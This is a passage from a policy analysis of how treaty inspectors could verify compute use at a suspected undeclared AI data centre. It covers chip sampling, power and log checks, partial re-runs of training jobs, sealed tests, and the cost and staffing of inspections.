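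| Count chips and sample serial numbers | Whether the owner should have declared the site, and whether its list is true | Computing capacity and suppliers | Yes |
| Compare power and cooling with declared use | Large gaps between the declared chips and the real load | When customers or agencies are active | Roughly |
| Examine logs | What the operator claims each chip did | Customers, projects and methods | Yes, but the operator may have falsified them |
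| Re-run part of a declared job | Whether the operator really ran that job | Code, data and models, unless the test is sealed | Not between rival states |

### At the gates

Watching the exits protects hardware better than data. At eight chips to a server, 36,000 chips fill 4,500 servers. To empty the building in 24 hours, a host would have to load a server every 19 seconds, and inspectors at the gates would see the trucks. But a trained model is a set of files that an employee could carry out on a portable drive. The MIRI agreement, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, would let officials search people and private cars on the way out.

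The files could also leave over the building's internet connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, describes a way to monitor all traffic on this connection without either side having to trust the other's processors. The method supplies raw evidence of what the chips did, but it does not address undeclared computers. Equipment that inspectors installed on arrival would miss anything sent before then. Inspectors could instead ask the host to disconnect the building, but this would cut off every customer, so an honest host would have a good reason to refuse.

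Some of the evidence will still be there a week later. The host cannot quickly replace the chips, the cables between them, the cooling plant or the substation, and the electricity company and the chip supplier keep their own records. Other evidence can disappear in minutes. The operator can stop a running job, delete stored models and logs, and cut the power, which empties the chips' working memory. Inspectors who arrive late can therefore usually establish what the building is capable of and whether its owner should have declared it, but they may not be able to find out what the owner did there.

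This is a reason for the host's duties to begin when it receives notice. Under the chemical rules, the host can wait until 12 hours after the inspectors land before it starts recording departing vehicles. The host of a data centre could instead be required to stop deleting files at once and send the inspectors a hash of every log, which is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The inspectors could not work out a log's contents from its hash, but if they later received the log, they could repeat the calculation to see whether it had changed. The host could then keep its logs private but could not rewrite them undetected after learning what the inspectors wanted to see, though it might have falsified them earlier.

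### What the site can compute in the meantime

Delay also gives the owner time to finish a prohibited run. The amount of compute is

*number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds*

Scher and colleagues give the peak speed of an H100 as 989 trillion operations per second, or about 10¹⁵, in a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Training runs fall short of this peak because chips wait for data and for one another. One calculation in the table assumes that they reach 40 per cent of it. MIRI's drafters use 50 per cent, which they call "realistic but optimistic", and an 8-bit format in which the chip works about twice as fast. The table shows both calculations for 36,000 chips.

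| Time before inspectors enter | 40% of peak, 16-bit | 50% of peak, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (MIRI agreement) | 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP | 3.1×10²⁴ FLOP |
| 108 hours (chemical weapons rule) | 5.6×10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4×10²⁵ FLOP |

All four figures exceed the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the lower speed, the site could do more computation in 108 hours than the roughly 5×10²⁴ FLOP OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B, an openly released model. At the higher speed, it would also pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on its developer.

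Even a 24-hour deadline is too long to interrupt a training run that began when the host received notice, because at the lower speed the site would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 hours. The MIRI agreement sets a stricter cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models, which the site would reach in less than two hours. The IAEA can get access within two hours only because its inspectors are already on the site. No team could reach an undeclared building that fast unless it was already in the country.

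A host that expected inspectors would be more likely to copy a finished model and delete the original before they arrived than to decide against starting a training run. Copying and deleting a model takes much less than a day. A shorter deadline therefore does more to preserve evidence than to prevent training.

### Rooms, cables and chips

Inspectors first have to confirm that they are in the right place and have seen all of it. The text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site entitles a chemical inspection team to use approved location-finding equipment and requires the host to provide a scale drawing of every structure. At a data centre, inspectors could also follow the power cables and cooling pipes from the plant that feeds them, because a room full of AI chips needs a lot of power and cooling. A locked room with heavy cables running into it would need an explanation even if the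 host had left it off the drawing.

The wiring between servers is a clue to their use. Training spreads one calculation over many chips, which constantly exchange results, while running an existing model for customers needs much less traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore suggest a safeguard in which groups of, say, 128 chips have fast connections among themselves but slow ones to the rest of the building. This would be enough to answer customers' questions but not to train a large model efficiently. Inspectors who found this arrangement throughout a building would have some reason to believe that it only ran existing models. Fast connections are weaker evidence of training, since scientific supercomputers use them too. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken both kinds of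 evidence.

The MIRI agreement treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place or if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second. A fast cable to a warehouse next door could therefore make both buildings part of the same undeclared cluster. But the team would have permission to enter only one of them, so negotiators should decide in advance whether inspectors may follow a cable into another building.

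If a site is undeclared, inspectors can tell almost at once whether the owner should have declared it by counting chips. The limit is 16 H100s, and three eight-chip servers exceed it. A full count is still useful because it shows how much computing the owner could have done.

Sampling helps when the host has provided a list. Suppose the government answers the accusation by registering all 36,000 chips with their serial numbers, and the inspectors want to know whether the register is accurate. An irregular chip is one that does not match it, for example because its number belongs to another site. If 1 per cent of the chips are irregular, the chance that *n* random picks include at least one is about

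*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

This formula reaches 95 per cent at 299 chips, compared with 297 for the exact formula. It simplifies the formula for choosing rooms at random at Chamberlain, and the simplification works because picking one chip barely changes the odds for the next at such a large site.

The required sample hardly depends on the size of the site, but it grows quickly as the share of irregular chips falls. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one irregular chip, inspectors would have to check about 2,900 chips if 0.1 per cent were irregular, and 34,200 if only one was. The right sample size depends on what the missing chips could do. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 360 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 80 days, while 36 would need more than two years. A sample of about 300 is therefore a reasonable minimum, and a much larger one would add little.

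The inspectors should draw positions from the floor plan they have checked. If they drew from the host's list instead, they could never select a chip missing from it, just as the draw at Chamberlain could not have included a room without a number. They could then draw chips from the list and search for them on the floor, which would reveal whether the host had moved any of them elsewhere after registering them.

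Software can list every chip's serial number in minutes, but the host controls the software. Reading the labels on the chips themselves takes longer, because technicians have to switch off each server and open it. If this took two people half an hour per server, five pairs could check 299 chips, each in a different server, in about 30 hours, well within the 84 hours allowed at a chemical site. Checking all eight chips in each open server would reduce the number of servers to open if the irregular chips were scattered around the building, but if they filled whole servers, inspectors would still have to open about 290.

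Manufacturers' sales records can show where a chip was supposed to go, but ownership records have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. In the first months of a treaty, a chip whose number matched no record would therefore be a reason to ask questions, not proof of concealment.

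### Power and logs

Inspectors can check the declared chip count against electricity meter readings. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 H100s with their cooling would draw about 14 megawatts. If the host declared 10,000 chips but the building drew 50 megawatts, the host would have to explain the other 36. Inspectors can also check the count against the capacity of the cooling plant, which the owner cannot alter by editing a file.

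It is harder to tell from power use what the chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 monitoring and enforcement methods by how close they are to practical use. Power monitoring is ready for coarse detection, but climate models and financial simulations also use a lot of power. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest training.

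Software can do better by combining power use with network traffic and chip activity. In research that Ansari cites, such programs identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. If a program were equally accurate on training and other work, a positive result would raise a suspicion of 10 per cent to about 68 per cent, according to O'Neill's formula. But researchers have not systematically tested these programs against operators who disguise training as other work, so the real figure could be much lower.

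Small percentage errors also matter more at a big site. If inspectors could estimate its activity only to within 5 per cent, they could miss the work of 1,800 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days.

Logs can show which jobs ran, when, on how many chips and for whom. Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing, and Ansari considers these records usable now. The records do not cover companies that run their own machines or what a customer did with another provider.

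Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could use the logs to add up the chip-hours of all the verified jobs and check whether enough remained for a prohibited run. In 30 days, 36,000 chips provide about 26 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 700,000 of them, or 2.7 per cent. To rule out a single run, inspectors would have to account for more than 97 per cent of the chip-hours. An honest operator may well have left more than 2.7 per cent idle, so this method alone could not always clear it. The utility's hourly readings could help show whether the chips were really idle.

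Staff may be able to explain gaps in the logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes interviews as relatively simple to arrange. But interviews are less useful if a guilty employee can lie well. The host at Chamberlain told almost all its workers to stay at home, so a treaty would need to require that the people who run the machines remain available.

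### Repeating part of a job

The strongest check on a log is to repeat some of the work. The operator hands over the code, the data and a saved copy of the model from the start of a randomly chosen segment of the job. The inspectors rerun the segment and compare the results. A match is good evidence that the operator ran the declared job, but the chips could also have done other work, so inspectors would still need to account for the remaining chip-hours.

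Inspectors would not need much equipment to check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Suppose an operator declares a run of 10²³ FLOP, divided into 10,000 equal segments. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, inspectors who repeat 299 chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. On 128 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the work would take about 16 hours. But the operator would need to have saved the model at the start of every segment, which the owner of an undeclared site would have had no reason to do.

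Finding a computer that both sides trust is harder. The host will not want its models on the inspectors' machines, and the inspectors cannot rely on results from the host's machines. Scher and Thiergart call such trusted equipment "a tall order". Two honest runs of the same job can also differ slightly, so the inspectors have to allow for some mismatch, which a dishonest operator could exploit. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

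### What would replace the right to log off

A chemical inspection team can do most of its work with every computer switched off, because the main evidence is in the reactors, drums and drains. The Chemical Weapons Convention can therefore let the host cover its computers and log them off. In a data centre, using the same right would hide almost everything except the building and its hardware, and shutting down the chips would destroy the evidence of the jobs they were running. The chemical rules would still require the host to try to address the suspicion in another way, but they give no guidance for cases where the computers themselves are under suspicion.

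Unlimited access would be just as unworkable. Inspectors could copy models that a company had spent heavily to develop, or read the files of hospitals and banks that had rented computing power but never agreed to an inspection.

A replacement rule could require the host to disclose the number and type of chips, the connections between them, their power use, and when each job started and stopped. The host could withhold its models, code and customers' data from the inspectors. In return, it would have to leave the machines running, or save a copy of their state before shutting them down, and submit the withheld material to a sealed test.

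*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an online working draft, describes a way to check what chips have been doing at sites under regular monitoring. Devices on the data centre's cables would compute hashes of the traffic and give the inspecting side only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. Later the inspecting side would choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator would have to feed the matching data into an isolated computer on the site. The inspectors would receive only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the chips had been training a model. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because several different processors would repeat the important calculations and compare the results.

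Baker and colleagues point out that a test can return as little as "pass" or "fail", which leaves little room to extract secrets. They also discuss Confidential Computing, a security feature of some existing chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect governments could break current versions. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this and related security technology.

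Sealed tests have the same weakness as the OPCW's blinding software, which cannot report a chemical missing from its lists. Inspectors get answers only to questions that both sides approved beforehand, so they cannot follow up on anything unexpected. Letting them ask further questions during the test would help, but would make secrets harder to protect.

The tests would also be weaker at an undeclared building, where nobody had installed monitoring devices before the inspection. Inspectors would have no independent record of earlier traffic, only the hashes that the host supplied after receiving notice. Challenge inspections are most useful at undeclared sites, so they would have to rely mainly on hardware, utility records and interviews. A sealed test could still examine a stored model or a job that was running when the inspectors arrived.

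A mismatch in a test could come from a hardware fault or an error in the test software rather than from cheating by the host. If a system checked two million records a day and one in a million failed for innocent reasons, it would produce about two false alarms a day. The working draft recommends that both sides measure typical errors in advance and agree on how to determine whether each failure came from a fault or from cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving on, if necessary, to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

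### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Most of the other methods they examined need years of development, but they think physical access can often make up for missing technology.

Researchers are less sure how long the other methods would take. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on device for monitoring chips in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues expect fitting monitoring mechanisms to take one to two years if governments already know where the chips are. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to build secure monitoring into new chips, and another four years before enough of them are in use. These estimates differ partly because some are for adding devices to existing chips and others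 are for introducing new chips. The working draft sets a target of weeks or months, using parts already on sale, but the design has not been built and its author invites readers to find mistakes.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious about such devices, expecting that a determined government could get around both the security features in chips and the external sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect continuous monitoring of declared sites to be sufficient, partly because the operator could cut the power to all of a site's chips from a single point if doubts remained about what the chips were doing. Cutting the power would stop a prohibited run but could destroy evidence of its purpose. An honest operator could also lose the use of its data centre because of a doubt it could not resolve.

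### Cost, pay and skills

According to the working draft, governments and companies will accept a monitoring system only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At the price of $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, the chips in the 50-megawatt building would cost about $1.1 billion, so the system would have to cost less than about $108 million, and ideally less than about $11 million. Replacing chips whose built-in security proved inadequate would cost far more. Four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

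Inspectors' salaries look small compared with these sums. Thirty specialists earning $500,000 a year, the bottom of the Uppsala researchers' range for senior AI engineers, would cost $15 million a year, and the same team could inspect many sites. The total cost is probably less of an obstacle than fitting these salaries into an international organisation's pay scale, because the organisation might have to pay an AI engineer several times as much as a chemist.

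Most of the inspection team could be electricians, data-centre technicians and auditors, who could watch the gates, trace cables, open servers and compare meter readings with invoices. The team would also need AI specialists to judge whether a log was plausible and to prepare a re-run.

The proposals differ on how much of this work people should do. The MIRI agreement expects inspectors to need continuous physical access to declared chips at first, and notes that the US nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. The working draft would automate the work wherever possible, because the system would have to check millions of jobs a day and every person who sees confidential data could leak it. Automation could reduce the staff needed at declared sites, but an undeclared building would have none of the automated equipment installed, so a visiting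 team would have to bring its own specialists.
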